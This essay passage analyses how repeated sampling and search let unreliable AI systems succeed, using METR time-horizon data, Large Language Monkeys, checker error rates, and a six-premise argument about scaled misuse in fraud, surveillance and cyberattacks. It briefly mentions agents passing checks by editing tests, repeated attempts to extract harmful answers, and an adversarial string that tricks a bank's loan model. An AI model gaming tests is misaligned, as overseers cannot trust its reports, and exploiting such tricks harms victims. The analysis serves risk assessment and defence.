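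Real systems fall somewhere in between. On METR's tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, a third never and a third sometimes. If we assume a 50% chance per attempt on the tasks it sometimes solved, its average success rate is 50%, and the formula predicts at least one success in ten attempts on 99.9% of the tasks. The true figure would be 67%, because more attempts don't help on the tasks it never solves. It would also succeed in all ten attempts on 33% of the tasks, compared with the formula's 0.1%. When difficulty varies this much between tasks, search helps less than the formula predicts, and unbroken runs of success are more likely.

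The same pattern appears in METR's data on many models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

A searcher can get around this by switching to a different problem. Suppose 2% of computers have a flaw that a certain program always exploits, and the rest are safe from that program. A million attempts on one safe computer will achieve nothing, but one attempt on each of a million computers will open 20,000. So uneven difficulty protects a specific target much better than it protects a population in which any victim will do.

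The attempts may also be correlated, as when identical copies all make the same mistake. A bank that locks an account after three wrong passwords stops the search at k = 3, however many copies the thief has.

### The repeated-sampling experiments

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made repeated attempts a research subject, though it is now mainly of historical interest because its models were far weaker than today's. It gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in sets of school mathematics, competitive programming and formal proofs, with some randomness so that the attempts differed. It also gave them up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, each with tests that show whether a repair works.

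DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time repaired 43% with one attempt. Several attempts by one model could also cost less than a single attempt by another. Using the same tools, five attempts by the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o repaired 24% for $39 and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 26.7% for $51.

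These gains are large, but much smaller than the formula gives for the average success rate. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of repair, five attempts would repair 58% of them and 250 would repair practically all. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, where the formula gives 86%. Search can't find an answer that a model practically never produces. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

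Across problems, success grew with the number of attempts along a smooth curve, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain. The puzzle is that the formula makes the chance of failure on any one problem shrink exponentially, so that each extra attempt multiplies it by the same factor, 1 − p. Averaged over a whole benchmark, though, failure shrank much more slowly, roughly in proportion to

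k^(−b)

where b is a constant that depends on the model and the benchmark. If b is 1, doubling the attempts halves the share of unsolved problems. If b is 0.3, halving that share takes ten times as many attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues first confirmed that individual problems do follow the exponential formula. They then showed that the slow average comes from a small group of very hard problems. A simple case makes this clear. Suppose the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

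∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

so nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every problem had the average rate of 50%, nine attempts would leave 0.2%. Easy problems drop out early, and from then on nearly all the failures come from problems with a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the k^(−b) curve appears only if there are enough such problems, with the number near p = 0 following a matching curve of its own.

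The same pattern appeared when people repeatedly tried to get models to answer harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request in the set eventually succeeded, so no group of very hard requests slowed the curve.

Developers can also use this explanation to predict what a much longer search would find, by estimating the spread of success rates from a modest number of attempts. In tests on artificial data, this method had about a tenth of the error of the usual one, or matched its accuracy with at most a hundredth of the computing. A company may therefore be able to learn how its model will behave over a million attempts by strangers without making a million attempts itself.

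### What a checker has to do

DeepSeek's 56% is the share of faults for which at least one of 250 attempts passed the tests. Without the tests, somebody would have had to pick the right repair from those attempts. Brown and colleagues measured how much difference it makes to have such a check, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. With 100 attempts, the model produced the right answer at least once for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts for 98.4%. They then tried to choose one answer per problem, either by taking the most common or by having another model score them all. With the method that improved more, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5% with 100 attempts to 41.4% with 10,000.

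A checker that makes a few mistakes can also ruin a search for something rare. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and suppose it accepts every right one. Then the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 0.1% of attempts are right (p) and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones (f). Out of 100,000 attempts, it accepts all 100 right answers and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. About nine in ten of the 1,099 accepted answers are therefore wrong, even though the checker judges 99% of all answers correctly. More attempts don't change this proportion, because right and wrong acceptances grow together. For half of the accepted answers to be right, wrong acceptances have to be as rare as right answers.

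A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would accept only about 10 of the 999 wrong answers, leaving 100 right answers out of about 110. A second copy of the same checker would add nothing, because it would make the same mistakes.

Rejecting right answers hurts a search less than accepting wrong ones. A checker that rejects half of the right answers doubles the number of attempts needed, but if it accepts no wrong answers, every answer it accepts is still correct.

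The chance of a wrong acceptance can also grow during a search, because the model may find a way to pass the check without doing the job. For example, a programming agent might edit the test instead of the program. METR looks for such tricks whenever it evaluates a model's time horizon. It flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before it settles the scores.

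Formal proofs have some of the best checkers. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program verifies every step of a proof from the axioms up, so a search can run to millions of attempts without letting a faulty proof through. Lean can't verify that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, so somebody has to read the statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

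Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose are much harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had not been published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness in such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, the company at first thought that six of the solutions were probably right, then withdrew one. It had wrongly accepted one of the six even though each answer received a great deal of attention.

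In some searches, checking an attempt takes almost no time or effort. A thief who tries a stolen password learns at once whether it works, because the computer accepts or rejects it. A chemist looking for a new drug has to make and test each candidate, which can take years. A model with the same chance of success per attempt could therefore be very useful to the thief and of little use to the chemist.

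### Tasks with many steps

The brittleness view is strongest for long tasks, where the agent must get every step right. If a job has twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole job only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰).

A check after each step changes this completely. Suppose the agent can tell whether a step worked and may try it up to three times. It then fails a step only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance of completing all twenty steps is

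(1 − 0.2³)²⁰ = 0.992²⁰ ≈ 85%

and the agent has become no better at any step. The extra effort is small, too. With unlimited retries, an agent needs 25 tries on average to get through the twenty steps. If it could check only the finished job and had to start again after each failure, it would need about 87 complete runs, or some 1,700 steps.

These figures depend on a reliable check. If the check accepts one wrong result in ten, the chance of completing the job with three tries per step drops from 85% to 54%. The errors that get through are likely to do serious damage, because the agent builds later steps on them.

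Retrying also requires that a failed step leave things as they were. A coding agent can restore yesterday's version of a file and try again, but an agent can't unsend an email that went to the wrong customer list. An intruder's failed step may set off an alarm that makes the remaining steps harder or impossible. Defenders can take advantage of this by making failures easier to detect, even if they can't make them more common.

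Many long jobs don't divide into steps that anyone can check separately. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier work. An early mistake in such a task may look like a success for hours. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

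Agents notice some of their own errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's paper on time horizons, attributes the growth of those horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that runs its code, sees an error message and tries something else is already searching within a single attempt.

### A constant rate of failure

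Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a very simple model of how success declines on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

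This predicts horizons at other success rates from the 50% horizon alone. For 80%, solving 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 gives

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

or about a third of the 50% horizon. Ord compared this with METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15. He considered that close enough, given how noisy the data were. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, collected METR's figures for two later models.

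| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured by METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |

Although three models are too few to establish a trend, all three did worse at 80% than Ord's model predicts, and the gap was widest for GPT-5.

A short 80% horizon together with a long 50% horizon means that the success rate falls quickly at first and then more slowly as tasks get longer. Ord concluded from later analyses that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" (rate of failure), and that the rate declines as a task goes on. If that is right, an agent that got through the first hour would be less likely to fail during the second.

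Zhao shows that the curves can't establish this, because they compare different tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 320 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Its 50% horizon across all the tasks is about an hour, but its 80% horizon is only 13 minutes, or 22% of that. The average failure rate seems to fall with length because the agent's failures on short tasks are mostly on hard ones, while the long tasks it completes are mostly easy. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

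Repeated runs can help test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, even if tasks differ in difficulty. Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao cites, found that it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Taken at face value, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, though Ord later concluded the opposite.

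But that calculation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao found evidence against this. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao compared problems whose steps a program could check one by one with versions that had twice as many steps. Average accuracy on the early steps, which both versions shared, was lower in the longer version every time. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. So an agent that gets 80% of steps right in a short job may get a smaller share right in a twenty-step job, and the 1% calculated above may be too high. Giving each step to a fresh agent with only the data it needs may help, though Zhao did not test that.

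People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and still more than 20% at 12 hours. If success halved with every additional hour and a half, it would be only 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25% because of an arithmetic slip, so the gap is larger than he thought. It may mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes, or only that METR's figures mix people of different ability.

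Ord's model is still a useful rule of thumb for how much shorter a job must be for an agent to do it more reliably. Under the model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For the public AI models with a 50% horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks of Kinniment and colleagues, that would be 23 minutes, and the measured 80% horizons suggest that even this is optimistic. A company that can't check an agent's work, and needs it to be right 99% of the time, could then trust it only with jobs of less than half an hour. A company with a reliable check could give the same agent a 27-hour job, run it seven times, and also have a 99% chance of at least one success, provided the agent had an even chance at that particular job on every run.

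### Search guided by a score

A search can go much faster if the checker scores how good each failed attempt was, instead of only passing or failing it. A bicycle lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can set the wheels one at a time and needs at most 40 tries.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for computer programs in this way. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate, for example by how fast it runs. Language models then suggest changes. The system runs and scores each new version, stores the good ones, and puts some of them into later prompts for the models to improve on. The collection of programs grows while the models' weights stay the same.

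The system described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard approach, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice, takes 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

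Most of the changes the models generate in such a search are useless, but the search can still succeed because it keeps the few that help. Suppose a good program is ten improvements away and each change has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the next improvement. Finding the improvements one at a time, and keeping each one, takes about a thousand tries on average, while getting all ten right in one go would take 100¹⁰. Checking each step of a long task helps for the same reason.

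Somebody has to write the scoring program, and it has to reward partial progress. That is easy when the score measures speed or the number of multiplications. It is much harder for a proof, where it may be impossible to tell that an attempt is close until the last gap closes, and a wrong password gives no information about how close it is. A badly designed score can also lead the search to the wrong result, as it did with Irpan's flipped block.

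### The OpenAI mathematics release

In October 2026, OpenAI published the largest set of results so far from giving a model many hard problems with checkable answers. The release, introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased internal model, with progress on 372 open problems in fields from geometry to computer science. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

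The model therefore made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They found that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean.

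The rest were checked less reliably. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction from it. Leech and colleagues counted 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but all three resulted from one error, which illustrates how mistakes spread when a system builds on its own unchecked results.

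The evidence is mostly against the idea that the release came from thousands of agents trying everything until something worked. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a subscription service. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000, and point out that this rules out swarms of 10,000 agents.

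Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, which blind search is often good at finding because a program can generate candidates and test them. Most of the results were proofs or disproofs that needed a general argument, which random trials would be very unlikely to produce.

There was still search in two places. Within each attempt, a single prompt gave the model room to try an idea, find the flaw and start again many times. Leech and colleagues estimate that a result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, or up to about 15 million words. OpenAI also searched across problems, giving the model 4,000 and publishing the 372 on which it made progress. This suits a company that wants impressive results and doesn't mind which problems they come from. A mathematician who cared about one particular problem from the list would have had about a one-in-eleven chance of seeing any progress.

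Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much a second or tenth attempt would have added, because OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. Ten attempts at each problem would presumably have produced progress on between 9.3% and 62% of them. The low figure assumes that the 372 were the only problems within the model's reach, and the high figure assumes that every problem had the same 9.3% chance on each attempt.

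Failures also add to the cost of each result. If they used as much computing as successes, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per result. That is up to eleven times the price of a successful attempt alone, but still less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

OpenAI left the failures out of an earlier announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, altogether. The company said there that the tokens needed to solve ten long-standing problems would have cost about $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out in August that it had not said how many problems it had tried without success. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that there had been about 500, which would make the success rate about 2%. If the rumour is true and each failure cost as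 much as each success, the ten results would have cost about $100,000. A reader who sees only the successes will overestimate p.

So the October results came more from what the model could do in one long attempt than from repeated attempts. But much of that ability came from search, through reinforcement learning. AlphaZero's network, for example, learned from its own simulations, so after training it could often pick a move without searching that it had earlier needed a search to find. Where a good checker exists, a developer can run an expensive search once and train the model on what worked, so that every copy has a higher p on its first try.

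## The argument from scale to harm, premise by premise

Copying and search can give an unreliable system many successes, but whether those are dangerous depends on the attacker, the target and the defenders. Written out in full, the argument from scale to harm has six premises:

1. The system sometimes succeeds at a harmful step, such as deceiving someone or breaking into a computer.
2. Failed attempts cost the user little.
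3. The user can recognise a success.
4. The target allows enough attempts before it reacts.
5. Success at such steps is enough for serious harm.
6. Defenders do not gain as much from the same tools.

None of these six premises requires the system to be reliable or general. If all of them are true of a target, the system's brittleness and narrowness do little to protect that target. A critic therefore has to show that at least one premise is false, and which premises are true may vary by target.

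### Two lock-pickers

An unskilled lock-picker who spends a minute on each door and opens one in a thousand would open about a thousand doors in a city with a million, if there were no alarms and nobody was watching. Trying every door would take one lock-picker about eight years of full-time work, but a thousand copies could finish in 17 hours.

Now give the same lock-picker a single door with an alarm. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that a failed try sets off the alarm. If the alarm bolts the door at once, the chance of getting in first is

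p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding (p) and a one in ten chance of setting off an alarm (d), the chance of succeeding before the first alarm is about 1%. A thousand copies taking turns have the same combined chance, because the first alarm stops them all.

The result changes if the alarm only calls a guard, who takes five minutes to arrive. A lock-picker who needs a minute per try gets about five more tries, which add half a percentage point to the chance of opening the door. A machine that makes a thousand tries a minute gets 5,000 more and has a 99% chance. So an alarm that relies on a person does little against a fast attacker, though it works well against a slow one.

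### Premise 1: the system sometimes succeeds

In 2019 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini went to a dinner where OpenAI discussed the dangers of GPT-2, an early language model. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) recalls that he went on Google's behalf to argue that the caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but Carlini later decided that he had been right for the wrong reason. The model was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about its successors had a point. Premise 1 was false of GPT-2, and running more copies of the model would not have made it true.

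Few people would now deny the premise for fraud or break-ins. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations cites a spying campaign, disclosed in 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work against about thirty targets. A critic can still doubt that such systems would work without human supervision.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider the objection that an autonomous attack program might stall in an unfamiliar situation, and that defenders could feed it misleading input. They answer that cyberspace is much more orderly than the physical world. Computers exchange messages in fixed formats with labelled parts, so a program doesn't have to make sense of a blurred camera image. Even simple programs can exploit this order. Two worms (programs that spread by themselves) did more than $14 billion of damage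 in 2017, although each was only a few hundred kilobytes and neither could adapt.

This is a good answer to accidental confusion but a weaker one to deception, because a decoy computer can send false information in the correct format. The worms are also better evidence about narrowness than about brittleness. They could do very little, but they relied on an attack that experts had built and that worked dependably on unpatched machines. Dubber and Lazar concede that the fragility objection "cannot be dismissed" and argue only that it doesn't rule out catastrophe once a system is robust enough to function. Premise 1 needs less than that, since it requires only an occasional success.

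Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but people on both sides of the dispute consider this a weak defence. Carlini points out that someone who asks for help finding a flaw may want to repair it or exploit it, and the question is the same either way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from April 2025. They write that you can't tell from a request for a persuasive email whether the sender is in marketing or fraud, and conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, in places such as email filters and web browsers.

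Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They may be right, but even a mediocre AI con artist can commit fraud on a large scale if it costs almost nothing to run and can write to huge numbers of people.

### Premise 2: failures are cheap

Carlini's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords. Most phishing is crude. Tailored messages, which might imitate the victim's boss or bank, work much better. But somebody has to spend hours or days studying each victim, so criminals have saved them for people with a lot to lose. A language model can do the research and carry on the conversation at a tiny fraction of the cost.

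If an attempt costs c and a successful one brings in V on average, the criminal makes a profit whenever the success rate is above

c / V

Suppose each successful fraud brings in $5,000. If a person prepares each message at a cost of $300, at least 6% of the messages have to succeed to cover the cost. If a model does it for 30 cents, one success in about 17,000 is enough. The model can therefore be far worse at fraud than the person and still make money from victims a person could not profitably target.

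The formula leaves out the danger of getting caught, which AI does not necessarily reduce. Let r be the chance that an attempt leads to arrest and L the cost of that to the criminal. The success rate then has to be above

(c + rL) / V

If one attempt in 100,000 leads to arrest, and the criminal would pay a million dollars to avoid it, rL is $10 an attempt. The 30 cents for the model adds little to that, and about one attempt in 500 has to succeed. Good policing can therefore undo much of the advantage that cheap AI gives a criminal. It does less against criminals who work from countries where the police leave them alone, since their r is close to zero.

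Defenders can't treat mistakes as lightly as attackers can. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Estonian officials and outside specialists observe that AI has made many attacks cheaper and easier to scale, while defenders still have to be lawful, reliable and right (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026). A fraudster loses nothing by writing to the wrong person, but a bank that freezes the wrong account has an angry customer and perhaps a lawsuit.

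Governments that spy on their own people also lose little when a tool fails. Carlini writes that in 1900 a government needed a team of people to follow a dissident. Wiretaps later let one person monitor many telephone lines, and software now follows faces across thousands of cameras and turns speech into searchable text. Governments still need people for part of the work, but those people are expensive, and some might refuse or talk to the press. A language model could take over much of what they do.

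One objection is that the model would accuse too many innocent people. If it wrongly flags one person in 3,000, it will flag about 100,000 innocent people in a country of 300 million. Even if it also finds all 1,000 dissidents the government is looking for, 99% of the people it flags will have done nothing. No fair court could use such a list, but Carlini asks whether the people in power would care. A government that wants to frighten its critics might not. The mistakes would fall on innocent people, so they would still do the government little harm.

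### Premise 3: the user can tell what worked

A thief knows a fraud has worked when the money arrives. The premise hardly matters in the surveillance case, because a government that doesn't care about false accusations has little need to tell them from true ones. But an attacker looking for an unknown flaw in a program needs some sign that an attempt has found one.

Automated tools usually look for crashes, but many flaws don't cause them. If an online shop accepts the same voucher twice, the program runs normally, and only someone who knows the shop's rules would notice the mistake. Programmers call this a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An attacker who searches for crashes can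 therefore miss all of these bugs, even with a billion attempts.

The missing signal may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Anthropic's researchers compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best, so an attacker may not need an elaborate substitute for a checker. A model could also guess the shop's voucher rule from ordinary knowledge of how shops work, and the attacker can test the guess by using the voucher twice and seeing what the shop charges.

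This doesn't help when the result is slow or hard to see. Someone who publishes ten thousand propaganda articles may never learn whether any of them changed a vote. A biological weapon would need physical work that no number of attempts on a computer can replace. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best place to stop one is where people buy the materials. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for theft than for influencing elections or making weapons.

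### Premise 4: the target allows enough attempts

Real targets fall between the two lock-picker cases. Suppose the million doors share an alarm, and everyone changes their locks when it goes off. If one failed try in 100,000 sets off the alarm, the lock-picker will open about a hundred doors before that happens, instead of a thousand. Email filtering works somewhat like this. When a large provider recognises a fraudulent message, it can block similar messages to all its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor count such filters among the most effective defences against phishing. They point out that the filters took decades to develop and work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

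Sharing warnings among defenders is most useful when an attacker's attempts resemble one another, as attempts by identical copies of an AI tend to. A criminal can ask the AI for more varied messages, but they still have to keep whatever made the original convincing.

The number of attempts an attacker can make with a software flaw depends on how long people take to install the patch. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines are patched each month. If attackers need three months to work out how to use a newly published flaw, only an eighth of the machines are still open to them. If they need a day, about 98% are, nearly eight times as many. Raieste and colleagues report that the time from when a flaw is published to when it is first used in an attack has fallen from months to days, and in some cases to hours. An attacker can gain from working faster even if each attempt is no more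 likely to succeed than before.

Many machines go much longer without repairs. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Steve Blank (2026) argues that stronger protection for the most important software will not reach the "long tail" of less important systems, which will stay unrepaired for years. A bank can buy a system that detects attacks and blocks them automatically, while a small clinic may not know that anyone has tried to break in. Premise 4 is therefore a great help to an attacker who will take money from anybody, but little help to one who wants to rob that particular bank.

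### Premise 5: the successes add up to serious harm

In the Nintil essay *Set Sail For Fail?*, José Luis Ricón tried to work out how much harm a machine could do without exotic technology. Ricón had noticed that many people dismissed stories of AI catastrophe because of the science fiction in them, so the essay rules out advanced nanotechnology, AI that keeps redesigning itself, and any power to manipulate people beyond that of the most skilled con artist. The machine keeps its speed, its memory of all public data, and its ability to make plans too complex for people. Ricón argues that these are enough for plausible disasters.

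The essay is a useful answer to anyone who thinks AI would need miraculous powers to be dangerous, but it doesn't establish premise 5 for a brittle system. Ricón asks the reader to imagine a machine that can do any mental work any living person can do, a hundred times faster, and that also plans better than people. Its goal is to make Earth uninhabitable. Today's systems do have the speed and much of the memory, but a brittle system tends to fail at long plans. Ricón also thought the models of the time, such as GPT-3, were most likely safe to scale up.

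Ricón does make one point that applies to weaker systems, that a machine's danger depends on its surroundings. The same machine could do nothing of interest in the Amazon jungle and not much in seventeenth-century London. It is dangerous in a society where people can rent computing power almost anonymously and deal with one another through screens.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction between capability and power. They use "power" to mean the ability to change one's environment, which a system doesn't gain just by being capable. They would rather stop AI from gaining power than try to guarantee that a powerful AI behaves well. Permissions, spending limits and switches that trip automatically all restrict a model's power without making it less capable.

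The distinction between capability and power also supports the scale view, because a system with very little capability can have a lot of power. The worms of 2017 had almost no abilities, but they could reach machines that hospitals and shipping companies depended on. Judging premise 5 therefore requires knowing what each success gives access to, which can't be learned from a general measure of the system's intelligence.

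Some harms add up even when the acts that cause them are unrelated. A thousand separate frauds of $5,000 each cost the victims $5 million. Other harms require several different tasks to succeed and fit together, and those tasks often take people with different skills. Carlini observes that needing accomplices has itself been a protection, because most people don't want to help with an atrocity and each new accomplice might go to the police. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, a plot with ten accomplices has about a 40% chance of being reported. AI that replaced the accomplices would remove that risk, but it would have to do their specialised work well enough for all the parts to fit, and a mediocre system is poor at that.

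So premise 5 is fairly secure for theft and surveillance, but doubtful for a single catastrophe that takes many different steps. Governments can also weaken it. Raieste and colleagues recommend that Estonia assume some attacks will succeed and try to keep any of them from being decisive.

### Premise 6: defenders gain less

Attackers and defenders can run the same models, so search can help either side. Experts have not settled which side gains more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concluded that AI could change the balance in ways that are "both significant and difficult to measure".

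A simple calculation shows why both sides can find evidence for their view. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find a share q of them, independently. The defender repairs a share f of the flaws it finds before anyone uses them. The number the attacker can use is then

100 × q × (1 − fq)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half |
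| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, and they begin to favor the defender later only if the defender repairs more than half of the flaws it finds (f > 1/2). So the balance depends at least as much on how quickly people repair software as on how good the AI is. If both sides use the same model, they will find many of the same flaws, which helps a defender who runs it first and repairs what it finds.

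Narayanan and Kapoor think access to AI often favours defenders, who can test their own systems and repair flaws before attackers find them. They are right about finding flaws, but repairing them takes longer. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to the maintainers of free software, and separately lists those the maintainers have fixed. It acknowledges that maintainers, many of them volunteers, now receive more reports. Blank expects attackers to stay ahead for now, and hopes that new defensive tools will eventually restore a balance. This pattern appears in the table's middle column and needs a high repair rate.

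#### Proofs instead of repairs

Defenders could also avoid the race by proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs for 123 free software libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic produced the proofs with the company Theorem, and Carlini was one of the researchers.

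The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see if any make it crash. Even billions of inputs are a negligible sample, because a 100-byte file can take about 10²⁴¹ forms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned each test's expected result into a mathematical statement that the program will end normally, without a crash or memory error, for every input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds in data.

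These proofs are a defender's most direct answer to search, because if p is exactly zero, a billion copies do no better than one. Claude also didn't need to be reliable to produce them. The checker rejects failed attempts, so the defender, like an attacker, can fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

The proofs apply only to a simplified model of a computer with a RISC-V chip, a type that few personal computers use. They cover only the chosen entry points, and EconoTimes reports that the team couldn't prove some targets and had to repair others first. A library may also contain logic bugs, which don't contradict the proof because they rarely cause crashes.

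As with Lean proofs in mathematics, someone still has to check that the formal statement is the right one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that writing this statement, and the accompanying model of the program, is now the harder part. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they are surely right. The software that runs a proven program can also be faulty. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer fuzz-tested a proven compression program and found a memory error in the Lean software that ran it.

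People also have to install the proven code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting each into use. That is sensible, because copying helps the defender too, and a proof for one popular library can protect millions of machines. But a new proof won't protect a clinic that hasn't updated its computers in five years.

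### The argument on each route to danger

For misuse, the first four premises are well supported when the attacker will accept any victim. Premise 5 is also fairly well supported if the harm is theft. Premise 6 is the weakest, because defenders have the same models and can sometimes block a kind of attack completely. If the attacker wants one well-guarded target, premise 4 is likely to fail first.

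The victim's own AI may also be brittle, which makes misuse easier. Carlini imagines an attack that this brittleness makes possible. A bank uses a model to review business loans, and criminals discover a string of odd characters that makes it approve obviously fraudulent applications, which a human reviewer would reject. The criminals can use the trick repeatedly, for loans of a few million dollars each.

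The argument has to be read differently for accidents, because nobody is trying to cause them. The harmful event is a failure, and a brittle system fails often. Premise 3 is reversed, because the harm grows if nobody recognises the failures. Premise 2 becomes the claim that failures cost the company running the system little, and this claim is the weakest part of the argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations are slow to trust AI with dangerous work. They looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old methods. They also give the example of driverless cars, which took more than twenty years to develop because each stage had to be safe before the next could begin. Cruise was less cautious than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, and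 Uber had to sell its driverless car unit.

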